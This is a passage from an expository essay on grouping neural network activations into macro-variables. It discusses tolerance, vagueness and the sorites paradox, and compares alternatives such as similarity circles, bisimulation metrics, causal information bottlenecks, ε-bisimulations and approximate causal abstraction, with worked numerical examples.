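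For activations, this means that a label is legitimate only relative to a stated set, and only if that set has a gap at the boundary. The earlier set of seven has one, because no activation lies between 0.42 and 0.70. We can call the first five Rome activations and the last two Paris activations without giving any near pair different labels. The row of thirteen has no such gap, so we can't label it this way. If someone finds activations that fill the gap in the set of seven, its labels are no longer legitimate, even though the original seven haven't changed.

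Similarly, if no ordinary response had an effect between refusal and compliance, those two labels would be legitimate for ordinary responses but not for patched points on a path from one basin to the other.

This response requires more of the data than any of the others, but it still doesn't guarantee a good macro-variable. The five Rome activations differ from each other by up to 0.32. Van Rooij mentions a stronger condition, under which any two members of a class are more alike than any two items from different classes, and connects it with hierarchical clustering. The five Rome activations fail that condition, as they failed a similar one from Kuroda and colleagues.

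### Halpern's robot

Halpern argues that indistinguishability is transitive. He imagines a robot that tastes coffee with a sensor that registers sugar in units of ten grains, so 0 to 9 grains normally give a reading of 0, 10 to 19 give a reading of 1, and so on. The sensor is slightly unreliable, and a cup with n grains can give any reading from ⌊(n − 4)/10⌋ to ⌊(n + 4)/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.

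Two cups with the same amount of sugar can therefore give readings one apart. So when we ask the robot to compare two cups, it sensibly reports them as equally sweet if their readings differ by at most one. Readings of 0 and 1 then count as the same, and so do 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 don't. Cups that differ by a single grain always come out as equal. By his formula, cups that differ by 28 grains or more always come out as different. (He gives the figure as 18, but cups with 6 and 24 grains can give readings of 1 and 2.)

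The robot's reports are non-transitive, but the underlying relation, "gave the same reading", is an equivalence relation if we apply it to cups tasted on particular occasions, with the robot in a particular state, rather than to amounts of sugar. Halpern concludes that intransitive reports don't imply intransitive perceptions. For human perception, however, Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, defends to a certain extent the traditional view that perceptual indiscriminability is non-transitive.

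That dispute doesn't matter for a neural network, where Halpern's distinction holds almost by definition. Exact effect equivalence corresponds to the robot's readings, and near-equality to its reports.

His argument helps less with getting useful classes. The robot has them because its coarse sensor gives the same reading for ten different amounts of sugar. The sensor also determines where each class starts, whereas a researcher who sorts effects into buckets has to decide that. A network whose effects vary continuously has no such sensor, so its transitive relation puts almost every effect in a class of its own. If some later part of the network responded in steps, it would act like the sensor, and its steps would be classes that the researcher had found rather than chosen.

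### How far the analogy holds

Calculating an activation's effect to many decimal places doesn't remove the sorites problem. We can count exactly 4,217 grains and still not know whether they make a heap. Likewise, we know all the probabilities in the row of thirteen activations and still don't know where the class ends.

Unlike "heap", "cell 3 of this partition" has no meaning until a researcher defines it, so the researcher can say that it starts at 0.50 without changing an existing word. Someone who announces that a heap needs at least 5,000 grains is changing what "heap" means, and other speakers may object. Frege and Russell wanted to deal with vagueness in general by replacing vague words with precise ones. This works well for technical terms, but it never worked as an account of ordinary language, because ordinary words stay vague and we have to reason with them.

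A researcher can therefore drop the tolerance premise without paradox, and dropping it costs little. Two conditions are easy to confuse here:

- If two activations have nearly the same effect, they are in the same cell.
- If two activations are in the same cell, they have nearly the same effect.

The only assumption about classes that the sorites paradox needs is the tolerance premise, that activations with nearly equal effects belong to the same class. The converse, that activations in the same class have nearly equal effects, keeps a macro-variable's values from being ambiguous. We can have the converse without the tolerance premise, as complete linkage with a cap showed on the seven activations. Its boundaries separate some activations with nearly equal effects, which misleads only a reader who assumes that different classes mean clearly different effects.

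So we still need to decide what the partition is for before we can say how large a difference matters. Similarly, in van Rooij's example, a road is a line when we plan a trip, a surface when we drive on it and a volume when we hit a pothole. A tolerance of 0.10 may be fine when the output is the name of a city, but even 0.001 may be too much when it is an instruction to delete files.

Purposes can be vague too, though. If a tolerance of 0.10 is small enough for the task, then surely 0.101 is too, and 900 such steps lead to a tolerance of 1, which treats all effects as the same. This is a sorites for the phrase "small enough". It is less of a problem than the original because a researcher can choose 0.10, state that choice, and report what happens at 0.05 and 0.20. But 0.10 is a permissible stopping place in Raffman's sense, and no calculation about the network will show that it is the uniquely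 correct one.

The stronger reason to take the analogy seriously is that researchers usually give a cell a name like "refusal" or "represents the city as Paris" instead of just calling it "cell 3", and those names are vague. Suppose a researcher patches in an activation and samples 10,000 answers to see whether the model refuses more than half the time. The model refuses outright in 4,800 answers and complies in 4,600. In the other 600, it declines the request but gives some general information about the topic. The refusal rate is anywhere from 48% to 54% depending on how we count those 600, so the activation could fall on either side of the line, and sampling another 100,000 answers wouldn't settle which.

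Here the measured effect is already vague before clustering, so defining the cells precisely doesn't remove the vagueness. The researcher can stipulate that partial refusals count, which makes the rate exact but changes what "refusal" means and may mislead readers who have the ordinary meaning in mind. Or the researcher can follow the supervaluationists and claim only that the model refuses at least 48% of the time, which is true however we count partial refusals.

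## What can replace a partition?

Since near-equality usually doesn't determine a partition, a researcher could let groups overlap, report distances, assign labels with probabilities, or choose a stricter relation that is transitive by definition. For each option, we need to know what "set the macro-variable to v" would mean, and whether a finite list of values could still explain the network.

### Overlapping groups

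One option is to find every set of activations whose effects are all within the tolerance of each other, and keep only the sets that would break this rule if we added another activation. For the seven activations with "Paris" probabilities of 0.10, 0.18, 0.26, 0.34, 0.42, 0.70 and 0.78, a tolerance of 0.10 gives five groups: {0.10, 0.18}, {0.18, 0.26}, {0.26, 0.34}, {0.34, 0.42} and {0.70, 0.78}.

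Two activations have nearly the same effect exactly when they share a group, so the groups preserve the whole relation. The researcher chooses only the tolerance, and no group's diameter exceeds it. If near-equality is transitive, the groups don't overlap and are the cells of the usual partition.

Setting the macro-variable to {0.10, 0.18} means patching in either member, which fixes the effect to within 0.10. But patching in 0.18 also sets the variable to {0.18, 0.26}, and a variable should have only one value at a time. If we instead treat each group as a separate yes-or-no feature, we can't switch the features on independently. For example, no activation belongs to {0.18, 0.26} alone.

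The list of groups can also be very long. If effects fill the range from 0 to 1, every interval of width 0.10 is a group, so there are infinitely many. Even a small sample can produce a long list when the model has more than two answers. Suppose there are eight answers, and each of fourteen activations gives four answers a probability of 0.145 each and the other four 0.105 each. The activations form seven pairs, whose members give the higher probability to opposite halves of the answers. We can choose the halves so that any two activations from different pairs have exactly two higher-probability answers in common. The total variation distance is then 0.16 within a pair and 0.08 between pairs. At a tolerance of 0.10, a group contains one activation from each pair, which makes 2⁷ = 128 groups.

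The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's early manuscript *Quasi-analysis* presents a similar construction, a method for ordering sets using the theory of relations. In his 1928 book, usually called the *Aufbau*, he used it to recover qualities, such as a colour, from whole momentary experiences and the similarities between them. His term for such maximal groups was "similarity circles".

Carnap then shortened the list by keeping only what he called quality classes. A quality class is a largest possible subset of a similarity circle such that any circle containing at least half of it contains all of it. In our example, {0.10, 0.18} is not a quality class because the circle {0.18, 0.26} contains exactly half of it. The quality classes are {0.70, 0.78} and a separate class for each of the other five activations. They form a partition, but it is the same very fine one we got by keeping together only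 pairs that share a cell in every admissible partition.

One of Nelson Goodman's two objections to quasi-analysis, the difficulty of imperfect community, is that the members of a similarity circle may have nothing in common. In *Policing the Aufbau*, David Lewis illustrates this with four experiences. Experiences 1 and 2 share a greenish spot, 2 and 3 a brownish spot, 3 and 4 a smell of skunk, and 4 and 1 a cello tone. Experiences 1 and 3 also share a fright, and 2 and 4 a flute tone. Every pair is similar, so the four form a circle, but there is no quality that all four share.

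The same thing would happen if a researcher counted two activations as alike when their effects nearly match on at least one of several prompts. Requiring a near match on every prompt avoids this. In a model with two answers, all activations in a group then produce probabilities within one tolerance of each other on each prompt.

The companionship difficulty arises when one quality occurs only together with another. Suppose three activations match on prompt A, and two of them also match on prompt B. If matching on one prompt is enough to count two activations as similar, the only maximal group contains all three, so the pair that matches on B never appears as a group. Requiring a match on every prompt also solves this problem, because the pair then forms a group without the third activation.

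### Distances instead of classes

Another option is to drop the classes and report how far apart the effects are. Reinforcement learning has a well-developed version of this for systems that change over time. In a Markov decision process, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves at random to a new state. A bisimulation is an equivalence relation in which related states give the same reward for each action and have the same probability of moving into each class. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dishwashing robot. Changing the kitchen wallpaper doesn't affect its task, so a bisimulation can treat kitchens that differ only in wallpaper as the same state.

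Bisimulation requires exact equality, so it is as fragile as exact effect equivalence. Le Lan and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a distance that Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced. It is the smallest distance d that satisfies this equation for every pair of states:

d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + c · W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ]

R is the reward and P is the distribution over next states. The discount factor c, which is less than 1, gives less weight to later differences. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we must move probability to turn one distribution into the other, using d itself as the distance between states. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

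The definition is recursive, but we can compute d by starting with 0 for every pair of states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose states s, t and u have one action each, give no reward, and move to a state G with probabilities 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. Otherwise they move to a final state where nothing more happens. G gives a reward of 1 and then moves to the final state. Let c be 0.9.

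1. In the first round only the rewards count, so G is at distance 1 from every other state, and all the other distances are 0.
2. In the second round, turning the next-state distribution of s into that of t means moving 0.08 of probability over a distance of 1. The distance from s to t is therefore 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072. It is also 0.072 from t to u, and 0.144 from s to u.
3. Further rounds change nothing.

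Small differences add up here without any contradiction, because nobody has to say whether s and u are "the same".

We can adapt the equation to a language model by treating everything it has computed so far as the state and the next token of text as the action. The reward term becomes the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions. The model's next state is fully determined, so W is just the distance between the two next states:

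d(x, y) = TV(x, y) + c · (the largest d after any shared next token)

This compares whole continuations, but computing it exactly requires checking about 50,000 tokens at every step, so in practice a researcher would have to sample continuations.

With distances alone, there is no value v to set. The closest substitute is to choose a few landmark activations and set the activation to any whose effect is within r of landmark v's effect. Errors can't build up along a chain because we measure each distance directly from the landmark. If effects range from 0 to 1, landmarks with effects of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 put every activation's effect within 0.1 of a landmark's. This gives a finite explanation, though effects spread over many tokens could need far more landmarks.

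The exact classes at distance 0 don't give a short list. Zhang and colleagues study causal states, which group histories that lead to the same distribution over futures, and show that these are the coarsest bisimilar partition. If the symbols are discrete and the process depends only on the last k of them, there are finitely many causal states, at most one for each sequence of k symbols. With OLMo's 50,280 real tokens, k = 2 already allows up to 2.5 billion causal states. For continuous observations, Zhang and colleagues say that no general condition guarantees a finite number, so researchers have to assume that the number is finite or derive it from something else.

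Replacing a partition with a distance also doesn't remove boundaries from decisions. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if the states form a connected space and the actions are discrete, a deterministic rule for choosing actions is continuous only if it always chooses the same action. So a monitor that reads a continuous range of activations, blocking some answers and allowing others, must switch abruptly somewhere, however smooth the distance it uses.

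### Soft assignment

A third option is to give each activation a label with some probability. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen do this in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*. Let X be the activation, T its label and Y the output. An encoder q(t | x) gives the probability that activation x receives label t. The method looks for the encoder that minimises

(1 − γ) · I(X; T) − γ · I_c(Y | do(T))

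I(X; T) is the mutual information between activation and label, the number of bits that the label provides about the activation. I_c is the causal information gain, the average amount by which setting the label reduces our uncertainty about the output. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much control matters compared with compression.

Setting T to t has a precise meaning here. We pick an activation at random, with probability proportional to q(t | x), and patch it in. The effect of t is the weighted average of the effects of the activations that we might pick:

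P(y | do(T = t)) = Σₓ p(x | t) · P(y | do(X = x))

This definition always gives a definite answer, even for a badly drawn group. In the cholesterol example, setting total cholesterol to medium would mean choosing between the two combinations at random, which gives a heart disease risk of 0.45. Simoes and colleagues defend the definition by arguing that T is an artificial summary with no mechanism of its own, so we may decide how it acts on X as long as we are consistent. That is reasonable for someone who picks at random, but if a doctor prescribes one particular drug, the patient's risk is still 0.1 or 0.8.

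When γ is 1, only control matters, and the method recovers the exact causal partition if there are as many labels as causal classes. With extra labels, giving each class its own label is still optimal, but other solutions may be too. The proof uses the fact that mixing different effects increases uncertainty. If two equally likely activations give "Paris" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the output has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty given either activation, but 1 bit given only a shared label. If their effects are identical, sharing a label adds no uncertainty.

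When γ is less than 1, the best labels are usually blurred. Suppose the activations at 0.9 and 0.1 are equally common. Solving for the best encoder gives:

| γ | Chance that an activation gets the other one's label | P("Paris") after setting the first label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 or less | The labels carry no information | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 8.5% | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 2.3% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.90 |

So the effect of a label depends on γ even though the network stays the same.

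The method has no tolerance, but merging activations with similar effects loses little information. Merging activations with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.58 loses only about 0.005 bits, compared with 0.53 bits for 0.9 and 0.1. The researcher still has to choose the number of labels. The seven activations all have different effects, so recovering the causal partition takes seven labels. With two labels and γ = 1, the best division is the first five activations and the last two. With three, it is {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26, 0.34, 0.42} and {0.70, 0.78}. The three-label division breaks the tie that k-means left, but only by about 0.002 bits per activation, so a small error in the estimated effects could reverse the choice.

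Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. The hardest models how four possible gene mutations affect body mass in mice. The first two each have a small effect alone and a large one together, the third partly protects against the combination, and the fourth has no effect. The sixteen combinations of mutations fall into four causal classes. With γ = 1 and four labels, the method found these classes in 95% of runs. The ordinary information bottleneck, which measures prediction instead of control, missed the protective effect of the third mutation and treated the fourth as relevant, because the strain of the mouse influences both the mutations and the body mass.

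These classes have clearly different effects, and the researchers knew in advance how many labels to allow. Their theory covers only discrete variables, and they leave continuous ones, such as activations, for future work.

A finite explanation is still possible, because we can list each label with its effect. But an activation with a 60% chance of one label and a 40% chance of another has no single state.

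### Compressing states and actions together

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) combines soft labels with the distances from bisimulation. Rate-distortion theory studies how many bits a description needs if we accept a given amount of error. Here the description covers both the state and the action in a decision process, because the same action can play different roles in different states. When we walk, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg if the left is planted, and the left leg if the right is planted. Grouping the states alone would miss this symmetry.

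The encoder gives each state S a coarse label S̄ and each action A a coarse label Ā. The objective is to minimise

I(S̄; S) + λ · I(Ā; S, A | S̄) + β · (average distortion)

The first term counts the bits we keep about the state, and the second counts the bits we keep about the action given the state's label. The distortion is a bisimulation-style distance between the original state-action pair and the representative pair that the labels stand for. A larger β gives a finer description, and λ sets the weight of bits about actions relative to bits about states.

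Several older methods are special cases. If the encoder is deterministic, the result is an ordinary partition. If the distortion must also be zero, the partition is an exact bisimulation. As β grows without limit while the number of labels stays fixed, the method approaches a form of clustering that represents each group by one of its members.

Setting the variable to v could then mean using the representative of v. The system can produce the representative's effect, whereas the causal information bottleneck may give an average effect that no single activation produces. But other members can differ from their representative by more than the average distortion. In our example, suppose the distortion is the difference in the probability of "Paris", and 0.26 represents the first five activations while 0.70 represents the last two. The average distortion is 0.08, but two activations are 0.16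 from their representative. Rosas gives conditions under which the average also controls the worst case.

Rosas also proposes starting with a coarse description and moving to a finer one once the error from incomplete learning falls below the error that the coarse description causes. An interpretability researcher could borrow this idea. Suppose sampling determines a refusal rate to within one percentage point. If the rates inside a cell differ by ten points, the researcher would split the cell. If they differ by half a point, the measurements are too imprecise to support a finer division. Rosas tested the method on small decision problems with finite lists of states and actions, so how well it would work on a language model's activations is unknown.

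### A relation that is transitive by definition

The last option is to keep a partition but define it by a stricter relation. In a labelled Markov chain, a transitive ε-bisimulation is an equivalence relation in which related states have the same label and their probabilities of moving into any union of equivalence classes differ by at most ε.

Setting the macro-variable to v then means choosing any member of cell v. The choice changes the probability of reaching any set of cells at the next step by at most ε. If there are finitely many cells, the explanation is a smaller chain with one state per cell.

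If we treat each of the seven activations as a state that moves to "Paris" or "Rome", the transitive ε-bisimulations are the partitions whose cells have a diameter of at most ε. At a tolerance of 0.10, these are the sixteen η-abstractions counted earlier, so every candidate is transitive, but the definition gives no basis for choosing among them.

Spork and colleagues show that requiring transitivity also has a stranger consequence. We adapt one of their examples to a tolerance of 0.10. Four states u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ lead to an outcome v with probabilities 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60. State s moves to u₂ or u₃ with equal probability, and state t moves to u₁ or u₄ with equal probability. If we group u₁ with u₂, and u₃ with u₄, then s and t both move to each group with probability 0.5, so a transitive ε-bisimulation can relate them.

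If we merge u₂ and u₃, which behave identically, into a single state u, s behaves as before. But s now moves to u with certainty. Since u₁ and u₄ differ by 0.20, u can share a cell with either one but not both. Whichever we choose, s enters the cell of u with probability 1 and t with probability 0.5, so no transitive ε-bisimulation relates s and t any more, even though both still reach v exactly half the time. The ordinary ε-bisimulation relates them before and after the merge, because u can be near both u₁ and u₄.

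So the answer can depend on whether a model stores one state or two identical copies of it. This matters for neural networks because two networks with the same behaviour may contain different numbers of redundant activations.

Transitivity also prevents some errors. Spork and colleagues describe a looser relation, the ε-APB (approximate probabilistic bisimulation with precision ε), which isn't necessarily transitive. It compares only the probabilities of moving into closed sets, meaning sets that contain everything related to any of their members. In one example, two states that behave completely differently count as nearly the same, because a chain of unreachable states joins the states they lead to into one closed set. Vectors that a network never produces could join activations in the same way. This can't happen if the ε-APB is also transitive, which makes it an ε-bisimulation.

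The two kinds of ε-bisimulation also differ in how hard they are to compute. An algorithm can find the largest ordinary one in time that grows at most as the seventh power of the number of states. Finding a transitive one is the NP-complete problem mentioned earlier, but checking a proposed partition takes polynomial time, so a researcher can verify one even when searching for the best is impractical.

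Spork and colleagues also define a stricter relation, ε-perturbed bisimulation, for partitions that become exact after small changes to the transition probabilities. They show that two chains are related in this way exactly when a transitive ε-bisimulation relates them and every cell has a central distribution, one whose probabilities of moving into any set of cells are within ε/2 of each member's. Limiting a cell's diameter doesn't guarantee such a centre. In an earlier example, three activations each added 0.10 to the probability of a different one of three equally likely answers. Their effects are 0.15 apart, so they can share a cell at a tolerance of 0.15. But no distribution is closer than 0.10 to all three, and a centre would have to be within 0.075. When a centre exists, the researcher can use it as the effect of setting the variable to v, with an error of at most ε/2.

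## What can be guaranteed about an approximate partition?

A partition guarantees that effects within a cell are close when each cell has a small diameter, whether or not near-equality is transitive. If no two members of a cell have effects more than 0.10 apart, then setting the macro-variable to that cell gives the same result to within 0.10, whichever member the researcher patches in. Transitivity alone does not guarantee this. The transitive closure of near-equality is an equivalence relation, but among the seven activations it put two with "Paris" probabilities of 0.10 and 0.42 in the same cell.

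Anyone can measure a cell's diameter after the partition is made, so diameters can certify a partition from any source, even a researcher's guess. Comparing all the pairs in a cell of 10,000 activations takes about 50 million comparisons. A faster check measures how far each member's effect is from one reference distribution, such as the cell's average effect, which takes only 10,000 comparisons. If no member is further than r, the triangle inequality limits the diameter to 2r.

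The certificate covers only the activations the researcher patched in. To extend it, the researcher can keep the same reference, patch in 1,000 new activations that the same rule assigns to the cell, and count how many are further than r from the reference. If none are, the 95% limit used in the search for gaps implies that at most about 0.3% of such activations are that far away.

### Grouped states must be similar, but similar states may be apart

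Reinforcement learning has definitions that ask for exactly this. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, use a function φ that sends each state to its cell, and require that

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) ⟹ |f(s₁, a) − f(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a

Here f is the quantity the researcher wants to preserve. The condition requires states in the same cell to be similar but allows similar states to be in different cells, so a chain of similar states causes no contradiction. The η-abstractions of Le Lan and colleagues have the same form.

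Abel and colleagues also bound the reward an agent loses by acting on the coarse description. Let f be the agent's expected total reward if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor c per step. The agent solves a coarse problem, in which each cell's rewards and transitions are weighted averages of its members', and uses the solution in the original problem. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − c)².

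1. Averaging within a cell shifts a value by at most ε. This can happen again at every later step, so the coarse values are wrong by at most ε + cε + c²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − c).
2. The agent may overrate one action by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so its choice can be worse than the best by up to 2ε/(1 − c).
3. It may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1 − c)².

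| Discount factor c | Tolerance ε | Bound on the loss | Largest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 200 | 100 |

The bound is useless in the third and fifth rows, because no agent can lose more than the largest possible total. It is informative only when ε is less than (1 − c)/2, so an agent that looks further ahead needs a smaller tolerance. The bound holds for any weights in the averages, so it doesn't depend on how often each state occurs.

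The bound depends on which quantity the cells preserve. If states share a cell because their immediate rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other, the bound becomes 2ε(1 + c(N − 1))/(1 − c)³, where N is the number of states. With 100 states and c = 0.9, even a tolerance of 0.0001 gives a bound of 18, which is more than the largest possible total of 10.

### What transitivity adds

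Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that these approximate relations aren't transitive and that finding the partition with the fewest cells is NP-hard. In his experiments he grouped states greedily. The result depended on the order of the states, so he randomised the order across trials. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, a tolerance of zero merged no states because no two had identical values. In a simulated taxi task, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without lowering the agent's reward, while larger tolerances lowered it.

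He also gives a transitive version, which puts two states in the same cell if, for every action, their values fall in the same bucket of width d. The loss bound still holds, with d in place of ε, because two values in one bucket differ by at most d. Finding the cells is easy in this version, since it takes at most one comparison for each pair of states.

Bucketing can produce more cells than the smallest partition within the tolerance, but at most 2ᴬ times as many, where A is the number of actions. Within each cell of the smallest partition, the values for any one action span at most d, so they cross at most one bucket boundary. Each action therefore splits the cell into at most two parts. Our seven activations have a single number each, so the factor is 2. The smallest partition has four cells, and the two bucketings tried earlier had five and six. With ten numbers per activation, the factor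 would be 1,024.

So transitivity makes the cells easier to compute, but the guarantee comes from the width of the buckets.

Abel extends the idea to an agent that faces many tasks. Two states should share a cell if they are similar on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks. An interpretability researcher might want the same for prompts. But apart from small errors, this definition also requires states that share a cell to be similar, so transitivity matters again. Suppose δ is 5%, x and y differ on 4% of prompts, and y and z differ on a different 4%. Then x belongs with y, and y with z, but x and z differ on 8% of prompts and should be in different cells. Requiring only that every pair within a cell passes the test avoids the conflict.

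### Two routes to the same outcome

Results in reinforcement learning bound the agent's loss, while research on causal models examines whether a coarse model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed system. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) require the predictions to match exactly. They warn, for example, against replacing three variables with their sum if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes, as happens with total cholesterol.

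Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, drop the requirement of an exact match, which they think scientific models rarely meet. They illustrate their definition with the El Niño study, where winds affect sea temperatures. From a particular wind map, there are two routes to a coarse temperature state:

- Set the winds to that map in the detailed model, compute the temperature map that results, and translate it into a coarse temperature state.
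- Translate the wind map into its coarse wind state first, set the coarse model to that state, and read off the temperature state it predicts.

In an approximate abstraction, the two routes may end some distance apart. α is the largest such distance over all allowed interventions and all contexts, where a context is a setting of the influences from outside the model. When α is 0, the two routes always end in the same place and the abstraction is exact.

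For a neural network, the first route is to patch in x and record the effect E(x). The second is to look up the single effect that the coarse model predicts for x's cell. On a fixed prompt, α is the largest distance between any activation's effect and its cell's prediction. By the triangle inequality, no cell's diameter can exceed 2α.

Suppose we divide the seven activations into the first five and the last two, and predict 0.26 for the first cell and 0.74 for the second. Then α is 0.16, because the activations at 0.10 and 0.42 are 0.16 away from 0.26. If we instead use the four cells {0.10, 0.18}, {0.26, 0.34}, {0.42} and {0.70, 0.78}, and predict the middle of each, α falls to 0.04.

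The value of α depends on which interventions we allow. Beckers and Halpern describe a coarse model of an election that replaces 99 voters with three groups. An advertisement affects all members of a group alike, so the coarse model can handle interventions on advertisements. But it isn't clear which coarse intervention corresponds to making one voter change their mind. Similarly, an α measured on natural activations doesn't cover arbitrary vectors, and allowing more vectors can raise α but never lower it.

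What can be guaranteed also depends on how we measure distance between outcomes. Beckers and colleagues leave that choice to the researcher, who might, for instance, give no weight to a variable that doesn't matter for their purpose.

### Averaging over interventions

A worst-case measure can be too strict. We can raise a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but someone setting a thermostat doesn't need to consider that case. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a distribution that says how likely each detailed intervention is, given the coarse one. For example, a heater with a fan probably spreads the heat fairly evenly. For each coarse intervention, they average the distance between the two routes over this distribution and over contexts, then take the largest of these averages.

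Suppose that setting the macro-variable to the five-member cell means patching in the activation with effect 0.26 in 90% of cases and each of the other four in 2.5%. If we predict an effect of 0.26, the average error is 0.012. The same prediction has an average error of 0.096 if all five activations are equally likely. The worst error is 0.16 in both cases, and someone who patches in the activation with effect 0.10 gets that error every time.

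Another of their measures is the probability that the error is at least β. They first define this measure for two models of the same variables. With β = 0.10, it would be 5% for the first distribution and 40% for the second.

### The order of approximation and abstraction

Researchers often simplify a system by first approximating it at the same level of detail and then grouping its detailed states. In physics, for example, we can treat gas particles as colliding without friction, then replace their kinetic energy with temperature.

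If we group the states exactly and then approximate the coarse model to within α, the total error is at most α. If we instead approximate the original system to within α and then group the states exactly, Beckers and colleagues show that the total error is at most kα. Here k is the largest factor by which translation into coarse terms multiplies the distance between an outcome in the original system and the corresponding outcome in its approximation.

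Suppose a researcher replaces a network's last few layers with a simpler version whose probability of "Paris" is always within 0.02 of the original, then records only the more probable of two answers and counts different answers as 1 apart. If the original gives 0.51 for some activation and the simpler version gives 0.49, the distance grows from 0.02 to 1. So k is at least 50 and the bound is at least 1, which guarantees nothing because answers are never more than 1 apart. The same can happen wherever a sharp boundary separates nearby effects.

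Other ways of coarsening the output don't increase distances. If we add up the probabilities of all the tokens that name a French city and record only the total, the total variation distance can shrink but not grow, so k is at most 1.

### Errors that add up across levels

Researchers may also simplify a model in several steps and want to know how far the last version is from the first. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that the error of the combined simplification should never exceed the sum of the errors of its steps.

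Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a room with two air conditioners, each with settings from 1 to 100. The first simplification leaves out one air conditioner's effect on the temperature, and the next leaves out the other's too. With both set to 100, the KL divergences of the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, more than their sum of 0.61. The probability of a temperature above 1 is 39% in the original model and about 1% in the final one. (Rischel and Weichwald report 0.01%, but their formulas give about 1.2%.) With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors of the two steps are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is less than their sum.

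We can do the same with the seven activations and total variation distance. In the first step, we group them into the four cells above and predict the middle of each. In the second step, we merge the first three cells and predict 0.28, halfway between their lowest and highest predictions.

| Effect | Prediction with four cells | Prediction with two cells | Error of the first step | Error of the second step | Combined error |
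|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The largest errors of the two steps are 0.04 and 0.14, and the largest combined error is exactly their sum, 0.18. The two steps shift the prediction in the same direction for the activation at 0.10, but in opposite directions for the one at 0.18, where the errors partly cancel. Building the two-cell model directly from the activations would give a prediction of 0.26 and a largest error of 0.16, so going through the intermediate model is slightly less accurate.

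This is the triangle inequality again, as in the drift bound for ε-chains, but with one term per simplification. There are usually few simplifications, whereas a chain of activations may have hundreds of links.

In addition to the triangle inequality, Rischel and Weichwald require that no translation between levels increases distances, which means k must be at most 1. In their example of what happens without this requirement, two points are 1 apart at one level and 2 apart at the next, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 2 without any further simplification.

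Their measure is weak as a guarantee about cells because opposite errors can cancel. Like Beckers and colleagues, they specify how likely each detailed intervention is, given the coarse one, and they expect a large error when these interventions have very different effects. But their formula mixes the outcomes before comparing them with the coarse prediction. In the cholesterol example, if the two ways of reaching a medium level are equally likely, a coarse model that predicts their average risk of 0.45 has an error of zero. Averaging each intervention's distance from the prediction, as Beckers and colleagues do, gives an error of 0.35.

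### Where the tolerance comes from

All of these guarantees depend on the tolerance, but none of them determines how small it should be. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, base that choice on the decision someone wants to make. In their example, they make up probabilities for a person's age at death given what the person smokes, and assign a utility to each combination of smoking habit and age at death. We can then calculate the expected utility of each habit.

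| Habit | Under 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or over | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1,947 |

Kinney and Watson object to Chalupka and colleagues' exact definition on two grounds. It puts Marlboro and other cigarette brands in separate cells, although the difference is trivial for most purposes. When it groups effects instead of causes, it also merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two outcomes have identical columns of probabilities.

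A tolerance resolves the first complaint without utilities. The two kinds of smoking are 0.004 apart in total variation, and each is about 0.25 from not smoking, so any tolerance from 0.004 to just under 0.246 gives the cells "smoker" and "non-smoker". A tolerance doesn't help with the second complaint, because the columns for early and late death are exactly equal, so the distinction between them has to come from what people care about. The same applies to a language model if two tokens with opposite meanings are equally likely after every activation.

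Their own definition puts two causes in the same cell if both have the highest expected utility or neither does. This is an equivalence relation, so it is transitive, but it gives at most two cells. "Marlboro" and "another brand" share a cell because not smoking is better than both. A poison certain to kill the person before 50 would join them, so we can learn from the cell which options to avoid but not how bad each one is. The definition is also exact, so if the best two options had expected utilities of 1,947.05 and 1,947.04, they would be in different cells.

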